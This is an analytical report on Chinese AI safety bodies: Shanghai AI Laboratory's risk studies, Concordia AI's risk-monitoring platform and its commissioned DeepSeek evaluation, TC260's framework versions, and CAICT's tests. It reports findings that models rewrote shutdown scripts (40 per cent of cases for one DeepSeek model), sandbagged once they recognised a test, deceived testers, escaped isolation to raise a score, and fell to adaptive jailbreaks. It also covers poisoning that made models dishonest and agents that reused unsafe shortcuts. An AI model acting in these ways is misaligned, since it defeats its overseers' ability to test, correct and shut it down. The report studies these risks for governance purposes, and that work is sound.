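Liu and colleagues added 17 difficult scenarios for cyber offence, bringing the total to 32 environments. The models had limited success, and they judged the threat of advanced autonomous attacks to be low at that stage. They also set an attacking AI against a defending one, which raised the success rate for repairing weaknesses by over 30 per cent. Their judgement of the threat soon looked dated. Two months later, the IDAIS signers gave a much graver warning about cyberattacks in London. In August, Concordia AI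 reported in a headline in its *AI Safety in China* that risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

The most impressive result came from the work on persuasion. After special training, one small Qwen model's opinions shifted 62 per cent less when another party tried to persuade it, and a larger one's shifted 49 per cent less. The training protects a model from manipulation, but it does not directly stop a model from manipulating people, the problem that put most models in the yellow zone in 2025.

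Liu and colleagues found that when 1 to 5 per cent of the training examples in a narrow subject were faulty, a model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects as well. Cleaner data helped only partly. A company that trains a model further on its own records could therefore make it less honest without meaning to.

They also studied agents that keep memories and build tools as they work. Such an agent may learn that an unsafe shortcut earns a good result and use it again, or pick up harmful code from the internet. Reminding the agent about safety reduced the problem in some cases but left substantial risk. Agents that took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not become less safe.

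Liu and colleagues acknowledge three limits of their methods. Determined attackers might get more out of a model than the testers did. A single round of tests cannot show what a person could achieve with a model's help over several months. In some areas they had no studies of how much a model helps people, so they relied on benchmark scores. All three limits could make a model look less dangerous than it is. In April 2026 the project page still listed version 1.5 as current, alongside a set of tools for running safety tests and diagnosing the failures they reveal.

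### Comparison with Western company frameworks

Anthropic published the first company policy of this type in September 2023, and others followed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists twelve developers with such policies. Most are American, and none is Chinese. Yang and colleagues intended their yellow line to complement policies like Anthropic's. It has a similar basic design, in which developers choose dangerous capabilities to watch for, test for them, and add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold.

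The main difference is that a company's framework states what that company will do with its own models, while the laboratory and Concordia AI wrote theirs for developers in general. Neither organization can make DeepSeek or OpenAI suspend anything, so a red-zone result would be advice unless the developer or a government chose to act on it.

The laboratory can run the same tests on rival companies' models and publish the comparison, which few companies would do for each other. But an outside tester usually sees a model only after its release, when a warning comes late, while a developer can test during training and look inside the model. The two kinds of framework would therefore work best together, with companies testing early and an outside laboratory checking their results.

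It is unclear how many developers use the Shanghai framework. Tsinghua states in its web entry for the 2025 report that international AI safety institutions have adopted it, but names none and offers no evidence. Concordia AI has since found a partner that builds frontier models, the Chinese developer Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). Three Z.AI employees contributed to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November.

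### Zhou's criticism of safety as an afterthought

In mid-2026 Zhou wrote in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's official magazine, that the country must stop treating AI safety as an afterthought, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026). He argued that companies build their models first and add guardrails later.

Yang and colleagues had already criticised the same habit in 2024, and Zhou has since described the change he wants as a move from making AI safe to making safe AI. His choice of magazine is more notable because it reaches officials who can write rules for companies, and Zhou himself also has a post in China's standards system. The CAC's existing procedure mostly examines services shortly before public release, so following his advice would require regulators to look at how developers design and train models. At WAIC in 2025 he had suggested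 that the government should monitor AI systems for vulnerabilities, according to Briefly's *Inside the Summit Where China Pitched Its AI Agenda to the World*.

Results from Zhou's laboratory give him some support. Liu and colleagues found that safety reminders gave agents only superficial protection, and concluded that developers need safety mechanisms inside the model itself. It is unclear whether anyone knows how to build these mechanisms. At the 2025 conference, Zhou proposed a five-level scale on which safety requirements rise with capability. A level-four system, able to outdo 99 per cent of human experts in many fields, would need the ability to reflect on itself as it evolves, but nobody has yet shown how to produce that ability reliably.

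The laboratory's main attempt so far is a family of projects called SafeWork. One project checks AI-written code by formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. This comes closest to the guarantees that Yao finds lacking in neural networks, though it covers only the code and not the model that wrote it. Another project, SafeWork-R1, is a reasoning model with extra training for safety. According to Concordia AI, the model's developers claim that this training gives it an intrinsic ability to reason about safety. Logogram doubts that the method differs fundamentally from how companies train their leading models.

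SafeClaw is even further from Zhou's ideal, since it isolates and monitors agents that may have had no special safety training. Businesses that wanted agents in April 2026 could not easily wait for a safer kind of model, so the laboratory promoted the sort of added protection that its director would soon criticise.

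## Concordia AI

Concordia AI is a private organisation that wrote the 2025 risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory. It is not under a ministry and does not build frontier models. Its influence comes from being useful to people inside and outside China. It explains Chinese policy and research in English, invites foreign scientists to Shanghai, and tests Chinese and American models for dangerous abilities. Foreigners therefore get a good deal of their information about AI safety in China from one organisation, which also takes part in many of the events it describes.

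### People, legal form and income

Brian Tse, the founder and chief executive, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile for the Singapore conference that April. He is an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, and used to advise the Partnership on AI, an American nonprofit.

Kwan Yee Ng leads Concordia AI's international work. According to Bush China Foundation's *Kwan Yee Ng*, she was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, and then worked with the international relations scholar Wang Jisi at Peking University. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng* lists work on the United Nations, the AI summits and Track II dialogues among her duties at Concordia AI. Both leaders knew the Western debate about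 extreme risks first-hand, which probably influenced Concordia AI's contacts and choice of subjects.

Concordia AI calls itself a social enterprise, while the Bush China Foundation's profile *Brian Tse* calls it a startup. Neither term specifies its legal form, since a social enterprise can be a company or a nonprofit. These profiles don't give a founding date, but Concordia AI had published its first report on Chinese safety work by the Bletchley summit in November 2023. It has at least eight staff, based on the people named in connection with its newsletter, its latest model test and its American visit in autumn 2026.

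Concordia AI gets some of its income from the companies whose models it studies. Its website lists consulting as one of five kinds of work, and in 2026 DeepSeek paid it to evaluate a model. Private safety groups in China have few other sources of money. Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers there had "basically no money" and that commercial providers depended on finding customers, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes adds that the available donation figures do not show how much independent groups receive.

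### Explaining China in English

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, is useful mainly because its writers judge how much authority a Chinese document has. Its issue on the July 2025 WAIC described a Global AI Governance Action Plan that proposed shared testing platforms, emergency response and a system for exchanging information about threats. Concordia AI cautioned that the conference, not the central government, had issued the plan, and that nobody had named an agency to carry it out. A foreign reader with only the English text could easily have mistaken the plan for settled government policy.

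Concordia AI also reports evidence that makes China look less concerned about extreme risks. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The same issue notes that China's official arms control white paper raised the danger of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but did not discuss biological or nuclear misuse.

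Other items concern public attitudes that official speeches would not reveal. In spring 2026, during the rush for "lobster" agents, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that people could use OpenClaw, a popular agent program, to spread misinformation. The phrase drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Such advice is one of the few ways foreigners can learn which AI risks the ministry takes seriously.

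Concordia AI also writes longer reports titled *The State of AI Safety in China*. For the fourth edition, published on 14 July 2026, it counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes. It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-written roughly one paper in ten.

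Monthly output of papers had almost quadrupled since the spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*. The comparison is rough because the 2024 figure is a six-month average and the 2026 figure covers a single month. Because the research is concentrated in universities, more papers will not necessarily lead to more jobs at independent organisations.

Some of Concordia AI's work brings foreign views to Chinese audiences. Tse co-edited a book on global perspectives on AI governance for a Chinese university press, and the organisation summarises its events in Chinese on WeChat. Its forums in Shanghai let Chinese researchers and officials hear foreign arguments directly.

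### Forums and private meetings

Concordia AI has hosted a safety forum at WAIC every year since at least 2024. The 2024 speakers discussed safety research, testing, guidance for developers and international cooperation. According to Concordia AI, they included Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, and Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the expert drafts of a national AI law, as well as Bengio and the scientists from Tsinghua, Shanghai and Beijing.

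In July 2026 Concordia AI renamed the event the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. The speakers included Bengio, Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan, Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under Biden, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology. Concordia AI listed three main subjects: open-weight models, AI that improves itself, and global governance. Xue also singled out the danger of self-improvement in his *People's Daily* interview later that month. The new name and the subjects suggest that the discussion had moved towards what AI systems might do on their own.

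The private meetings may allow franker talk. During WAIC 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and the Tsinghua institutes led by Fu Ying and Xue held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier for participants to disagree with their own governments, but it also keeps outsiders from checking which of them did.

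In October 2026, Tse and Ng visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to brief technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. On the same trip they met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended a private AI conference in Berkeley. According to a Politico report cited in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026), they said the discussions covered Chinese research and safety concerns, and the possibility of coordinating an international slowdown of AI development. American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same.

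Ng could tell them what Chinese experts think, but a commitment could come only from the leadership. Americans would normally seek one through the Chinese foreign ministry. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when American AI executives renewed their calls for a slower pace in September, the ministry called the idea "fearmongering". Concordia AI was still willing to discuss it a month later. This is some evidence that Concordia AI does more than repeat official positions, though Maxwell does not report what its staff said about the idea in private.

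### How the monitoring platform works

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 to follow models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Companies test their own models in different ways, and most outside tests happen only once, so neither consistently shows how models change over time. Concordia AI therefore runs the same kinds of test on each new generation of models.

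The Risk Index is based on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Some measure what a model can do, such as finding mistakes in a laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice computer system. Others measure how safely it behaves, such as how often it refuses a harmful request, resists a jailbreak or answers honestly. The results give each model a Capability Score and a Safety Score in each of the four fields. The index takes both scores into account, so the models of most concern are those that are highly capable and poorly safeguarded.

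Such an index can rise even when a model's safeguards are no worse. Suppose risk is capability multiplied by the percentage by which safety falls short of 100, although Concordia AI may weight its scores differently. A model that scores 50 out of 100 for capability and 80 for safety then has a risk of 10. A later model with the same safety score but a capability score of 80 has a risk of 16. If its safety score also falls to 50, the risk is 40.

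An index of this type accounts for capability, which the Beijing-AISI ranking does not, but it can rate a powerful model as less risky than a weak one. With the same calculation, a model that scores 90 for capability and 95 for safety has a risk of 4.5, while a weak model that scores 10 for both has a risk of 9. The powerful model might still be more dangerous, because one of its rare failures could be catastrophic.

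For its first report, on the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI used the cumulative maximum of the index, meaning the highest value any model had reached so far. The table shows how much this maximum rose over the previous year and some of the test results behind the rise, all taken from *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*.

| Field | Rise in highest Risk Index | Some of the test results |
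|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% | The best score for exploiting software weaknesses rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Biological risks | 38% | Four models beat human experts at correcting laboratory procedures; in one test, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests |
| Chemical risks | 17% | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons rose slightly; 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests |
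| Loss of control | 50% | Only four models scored above 80 for honesty, and 30% scored below 50 |

Because a cumulative maximum can never fall, these figures show only that at least one riskier model had appeared in each field, not that the typical model had become more dangerous. The GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk throughout, while DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax became riskier and then improved in the three misuse fields. Grok's loss-of-control risk rose sharply, as did the biological risk of Hunyuan, the model family of the Chinese company Tencent.

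The loss-of-control figure needs the most caution. Concordia AI uses a model's honesty as an early indicator of this risk because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. This is reasonable, but a model that lies in a questionnaire may lack the skill to escape human control, and an honest model could still do great damage by pursuing the wrong goal.

### The findings of 2026

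In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that risk trends were "splitting apart", with safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. A likely reason is that developers can train a model to refuse requests for weapons by writing many examples of such requests and good refusals. It is harder to write examples of a model keeping to its instructions during a long task that nobody is watching. The Beijing-AISI tests published in February 2026 showed a similar pattern.

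The risk index rises if capability grows and safety does not improve. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July and reported on 12 August that the indices had risen severalfold, compared with rises of 17 to 50 per cent over a whole year in 2025. More capable models could explain a large rise, but the new version makes the cause harder to identify. Changes to the tests or scoring can move an index even if the models stay the same, so the old and new values are comparable only if Concordia AI rescored the older models in the same way.

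The evaluation for DeepSeek, published in November, examines a single model in more detail. In Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Weibing Wang and four colleagues, including Tse, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with its predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. They tested the platform's four fields plus harmful manipulation. In all five, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best models. It could help people find and exploit software weaknesses but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

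When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to the DeepSeek model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails, which are checks around a model, recovered between 18 and 47 points. But DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so anyone can run it without those checks.

The most striking result was that, in tests without guardrails, the model rewrote the script meant to turn it off in 40 per cent of the relevant cases, compared with 12 per cent with guardrails. The testers also found that the model often identified the scenario as a test. It may therefore have behaved better than it would in real use, as if it were being observed, or resisted more because it treated the scenario as a puzzle. The 40 per cent figure is good evidence that the model can resist shutdown, but a poor estimate of how often it would do so outside the laboratory.

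### Whether a paid tester can be independent

DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation, which gives Concordia AI a reason to be lenient. Concordia AI responds that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, that the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. It also notes that the European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators.

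These terms prevent DeepSeek from changing an unwelcome report, but not from hiring someone else next time. Concordia AI also publishes risk indices for DeepSeek and its rivals, so it monitors companies that it may want as customers. An invitation to a workshop shows that European officials value its experience, but doesn't prove that it is independent. Its publications are the best evidence in its favour. The DeepSeek evaluation contains several results unfavourable to the company, and the first monitoring report singled out Tencent, one of the largest companies in China.

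The testers used only the model's public interface and did not examine its internals or observe its training. DeepSeek therefore did not have to share any secrets, but the testers could not investigate why the model resisted shutdown.

### What it may leave unsaid

Political censorship is the clearest gap. In a 2024 talk to foreign researchers, Ng said that Chinese AI regulation had so far focused on social stability and data security. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) describes the focus on social stability more bluntly, citing a July 2026 study which found that Chinese technical standards treat content that departs from Party-approved narratives as a security risk. Ng's phrase is accurate, but a newcomer would not learn from it that an AI model can be considered "unsafe" in China because of the political content it produces.

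The monitoring platform has no field for censorship. Concordia AI has an obvious reason to avoid the subject because it works in Beijing, but its focus on catastrophic risks would also explain the omission. American organisations that test AI models for biological weapons or loss-of-control risks seldom test for political censorship either.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) criticizes the search for agreement on AI safety more broadly. It argues that the Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The criticism applies to anyone who uses Concordia AI's reports as evidence that the two sides want the same thing, though it isn't aimed at Concordia AI in particular. Concordia AI's newsletter partly answers this criticism because its writers also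 point out where official interest in extreme risks is weak or vague.

Tse can be more diplomatic in person. Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up* quotes him as saying after WAIC 2026 that China was "positioning itself as an architect of multilateral AI governance", a description Beijing would welcome. A year earlier, his organisation had written in its newsletter that China's plans for an international AI body were too vague to judge.

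### Relying on one intermediary

Foreign writers sometimes rely on Concordia AI's work without their readers knowing it. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) cited the DeepSeek evaluation as a sign that Chinese companies were taking safety more seriously. The column mentions that DeepSeek commissioned "a third party" but does not name Concordia AI, so readers could not tell that the tester was a Beijing organisation that also advises companies, or look up its other work.

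Dependence on Concordia AI is weakest for policy, because the Chinese documents are usually public and other specialists read them. In *ChinAI #343*, Ding translates the main points of a 2025 safety report by CAICT. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes first-hand accounts by three analysts who went to Shanghai for the conference, and DigiChina asked several specialists to interpret Xi's speech there. A researcher who distrusts Concordia AI's reading of an official text can compare it with other specialists' readings.

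The organization's figures are harder to replace. EconoTimes used Concordia AI's count of safety papers to show that Chinese research was growing, and anyone checking that count would have to decide for themselves which papers qualify. Other Chinese sources also publish model test results. Beijing-AISI's are a useful check on Concordia AI's, but Shanghai AI Laboratory's are less useful because Concordia AI's technical staff contributed to the laboratory's 2025 test report and the framework behind it.

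The same problem affects expert opinion. Ng contributed to the 2026 edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues, as did Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, whose research is a leading source on China's safety institutes. Carnegie also helped host Concordia AI's workshop on crisis coordination. When people in this small circle agree about China, they may have reached the same view independently or learned it from one another.

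## State-affiliated think tanks and standards bodies

Readers can check an intermediary's account of Chinese policy against what state-affiliated bodies publish. The five that matter most here are the standards committee TC260, two institutes under the industry ministry, a think tank from the security system, and a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. None of them can impose a binding rule on its own, but they advise or draft for people who can. They rank the same risks quite differently, and much of the difference reflects the work each one does. This is a reason not to treat their publications as government policy, although their links to policymakers tempt foreigners to do so.

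### Three versions of TC260's framework

TC260, which answers to the CAC, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework during China's Cybersecurity Week every September since 2024. The versions share a basic structure, so readers can follow how official technical opinion on AI risk has changed each year.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides risks into inherent risks, which come from flaws in models, data and computing systems, and application risks, which come from how people use AI. Application risks affect cyberspace, the physical world, people's thinking or ethics. Loss of control is the last risk listed under ethics, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. The framework places it "in the future", when an AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. It proposes no specific remedy for loss of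 control, and the closest measure is a call for emergency controls on AI in government departments and critical infrastructure.

The AI Safety Governance Framework warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It called on developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training and to get better at tracing how customers used their systems. It also called for registering systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, much as the first IDAIS signers had proposed a year earlier.

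Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added a third class, derivative risks, for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. These range from lost jobs and electricity use to an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. The new version also listed the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons as a risk, and included measures such as kill switches and a way to return to an earlier version of a model. It introduced principles for grading risks by seriousness, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three classes of risk to the first version as well as version 2.0, but the 2024 text has only two.

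Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in version 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control, but no weakening of the Party's focus on information content.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some forms of loss of control as present problems. Among the ordinary safety defects of models, it lists that a model may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. It cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script, performed worse on purpose once they recognised a test, or broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve a test score.

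| Version | Classes of risk | Where loss of control appears | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Inherent, application | Last item under ethical risks | First official list of AI risks and remedies |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Inherent, application, derivative | Extreme case of a derivative risk | Risk grading and guidance for each stage of a system's life |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Inherent, application, derivative | A guiding principle, and all three classes of risk | Risks from agents and robots, and attacks that an AI starts by itself |

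In 2024, loss of control was listed among the derivative risks but not the technical defects, so an engineer reading only the list of defects would not have come across it. By 2026 it was listed under technical defects, risks of use and derivative risks. Under risks of use, the drafters describe an agent that launches a cyberattack to finish a legitimate task.

The preface of version 3.0 goes further, saying that AI has already shown a self-accelerating tendency, in which models learn, optimise and improve themselves, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their control. The summary above Thorbecke's newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) makes the weaker claim that AI "may show" such a trend. The list of harms that call for timely action covered national security, the public interest and individual rights in 2024, and by 2026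 it also included human survival and development.

The framework's treatment of biological misuse has changed less, because TC260 had named this risk from the start. On 15 September 2026, the day after version 3.0 came out, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk that people would use AI to make biological weapons. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, pointed to the new framework and to China's work on preventing misuse, according to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026). He did not discuss biology or assess the risk. A foreign official could use the framework as a basis for questions at the next meeting, but would still not know how likely Beijing thinks such an attack is.

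The framework also covers risks that few Western safety researchers would include. In both 2024 and 2026, the drafters listed other countries' export controls as a risk because they could cut Chinese developers off from chips, software and tools. The term *anquan* is broad enough to cover both blocked chip shipments and models that resist shutdown.

### What force a framework has

Nobody can fine a company merely for ignoring the framework. The CAC's regulations on generative AI, by contrast, are binding and require developers to assess and register public services. TC260's national standards come between the two. They turn general aims into procedures or tests that regulators can use to judge whether a company has met its legal duties.

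In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. This gives companies a reason to read it closely. Geopolitechs describes the first version as a governance "toolbox" and argues that the CAC, which has not rushed to issue new binding rules, uses the annual updates to keep its influence.

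According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 produced version 3.0 of the framework under the guidance of the regulator, the CAC, whose data and technology centre was among the main contributors. The framework is therefore good evidence of what the CAC's technical advisers worry about, but weaker evidence of what the CAC will require.

Companies would not have to deal with shutdown resistance, for example, until someone had written a test for it and decided what counts as a failure, and the CAC had added that test to its assessment. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data centre, acknowledged more basic gaps, saying that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which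 also helped with the drafting, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks.

TC260's practical guidance has tended to lag behind its frameworks. On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 of its framework, it released a guide to AI emergencies. The guide sorts incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and grades them on four levels. Under the guide, companies should report significant incidents to regulators. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found only brief references in it to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to loss of control. A company that followed the guide would have no instructions for a model that resisted shutdown, but its response team, regular drills and channel to the authorities could help in emergencies worse than those the guide covers.

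### The working group under Zhou Bowen

TC260 set up a dedicated AI Safety Working Group (WG9) on 20 March 2026. A group on emerging technologies had previously handled most of this work alongside subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs WG9. His criticism of treating safety as an afterthought appeared a few months after the group was set up.

The four vice-chairs come from organisations closer to the state. Concordia AI lists Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team; Wei Kai of CAICT; Sheng Xiaobao of a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security; and Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Zhou could therefore introduce foreign scientists met at conferences to people from organisations that seldom attend such events. Zhou will also need the vice-chairs' support for any standard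 on extreme risks, and they may care more about hackers and illegal content.

At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they arrive. He also wanted countries to explore recognising one another's test results. This would save developers from repeating tests in each market, but countries would have to agree on what counts as safe, which is easier for qualities such as resistance to hacking than for political content.

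On 4 April, TC260 published its priority areas for 2026, which Concordia AI expects to guide the group's first standards:

- Classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- Assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- Services in which AI behaves like a person
- Agent safety
- Guardrails
- Data security and personal information

The list does not explicitly mention loss of control or biological misuse. The closest items are agent safety and guardrails, since a standard on either could limit what an AI system does without permission. The list looks like a response to products Chinese companies were already selling. It came out during the rush to install "lobster" agents, and TC260 also drafted a guide to those agents, covering installation to removal.

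The group's mandate includes proposing a structured system of AI safety standards. TC260 published a first plan for such a system in January 2025 to implement version 1.0 of the framework, but by the spring of 2026 it had not updated the plan for version 2.0. A revised plan would give clearer evidence than another framework about which of the named risks TC260 intends to develop tests for.

### Why CAICT ranks loss of control so low

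CAICT, the industry ministry's main think tank on AI, helps write national standards, tests models and organises companies' safety commitments. Its staff can tell foreign counterparts what Chinese developers find practical. In November 2025 it published a 58-page safety report that ranked loss of control low, and Concordia AI passed that ranking on to foreign readers. The report sets priorities by the severity of a harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology that would cause it.

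The paper gives high priority to severe, likely harms that current systems already cause. It ranks data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as medium priority because they are common but relatively mild. It ranks AI self-awareness and loss of control over artificial general intelligence as medium-low, on the grounds that the potential harm, though very severe, is unlikely in the near term and the technology is immature. It still calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for these risks, according to Concordia AI.

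This is a sensible way to decide what a ministry should fix this year, but it can mislead when a disaster would be irreversible. If one risk is a hundred times less likely than another but ten thousand times as harmful, its expected harm is a hundred times as large. Immature technology is also a poor reason to wait if the defences take years to develop.

The ranking depends on a likelihood estimate from November 2025. Ten months later, TC260 cited reports of models that had disabled shutdown scripts and broken into outside systems. These incidents fall well short of an uncontrollable general intelligence, but under CAICT's method they are a reason to raise the likelihood estimate and reconsider the priority.

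The paper's evidence for self-awareness was weaker. It cited a case of AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language, which programs can do without being aware of anything. The paper did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed these risks before.

The report also explains why Chinese and foreign test results can be hard to compare. CAICT found that Chinese and foreign testers use overlapping methods to test for different things. Foreign testers tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers look more at whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. A high safety score from a Chinese tester may therefore provide little information about a model's dangerous capabilities.

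### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT takes cyberattacks much more seriously. Together with the report, it published full results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

The testers gave the models three kinds of task. When non-experts described a program in words and asked for the code, they got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of more advanced prompt attacks. When testers supplied code and asked for a malicious rewrite, the models resisted 53.7 per cent of the time. The models also made errors when explaining existing code, but CAICT considered this task less open to misuse.

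These figures reflect poorly on three leading Chinese developers. They may even overstate how well the models are protected, since users can remove an open model's safeguards. The tests included no American models, so they do not show whether Chinese models are worse. They also measure whether a model will write harmful code, which is much easier than carrying out a complete attack on a defended network.

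CAICT's published tests have not always covered the full range of its stated concerns. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, had categories for a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity, but Ding found that the update for the first quarter of 2025 contained only results on hallucination, the tendency to make things up. In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0, which added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The first results that year covered agents on phones and other devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks. The tests CAICT had announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of version 2.0's range.

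CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a separate report on industry practice, is dated January 2026. Its preface compares AI adoption to a flywheel of development and says that industry can grow well only with safety at its core, a view one would expect from an industry ministry. The report, whose contributors include people from the industry and public security ministries, also draws on foreign research. According to ChinAI's translation of its main points, it cites a German study of jailbreaks and Stanford's annual AI Index.

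### The commitments of 17 companies

CAICT also provides the secretariat of the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), and Yu Xiaohui is the alliance's secretary-general. In December 2024 the alliance published AI Safety Commitments, which 17 Chinese companies signed. They promised, in general terms, to organise safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their systems can do.

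CAICT presented an expanded version of the AI safety commitments at WAIC in July 2025, together with fellow CnAISDA members Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). The new version added promises on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks, according to ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). In February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on AI agents.

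CCID has published much less than CAICT on severe risks, so a foreign visitor would probably learn more from CCID about what Chinese industry wants than about those risks.

Little is known about whether the signatories have kept their commitments. ITHome reports that CAICT planned to work with them on disclosure and testing. But CAICT has usually published its benchmark results without naming the models, so outsiders cannot compare a company's promises with its performance. The secretariat also belongs to the ministry that promotes the industry, and has to keep companies willing to take part.

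Indirect evidence suggests that disclosure was still poor in 2025. That year, Chinese legal scholars and industry figures, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, published an article in *Science* on China's AI rules. Concordia AI reports that they urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier systems. The evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI in 2026 is the sort of disclosure the commitments call for, but nothing indicates that the alliance asked for it.

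### The security think tank on AI and strategic stability

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a large research institute that foreign analysts generally regard as part of the Ministry of State Security. Its publications are therefore among the better clues to how people in the security system think about AI.

On 13 May 2026, the first day of Trump's visit to Beijing, CICIR published an essay on relations with the United States. As summarised in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, CICIR wanted the two countries to build "constructive strategic stability" and named AI as one of the areas that need it. In nuclear strategy, stability means neither side has a reason to strike first. AI complicates this because some of the danger comes from systems that neither government intends to use against the other.

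The paper drew on the *International AI Safety Report* to argue that general-purpose AI was advancing rapidly and had become a global problem, citing the example of Mythos, an American model from Anthropic with advanced hacking abilities. It warned that loss of control could threaten nuclear, biological, information, financial and social security, and claimed that only China and the United States had the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective governance.

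CICIR's emphasis on two countries fits awkwardly with the official Chinese position. In September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution on their own, and that the UN should be the main channel. The two positions are compatible if the great powers start a process that others then join. Still, CICIR's position is closer to how the talks with Washington work.

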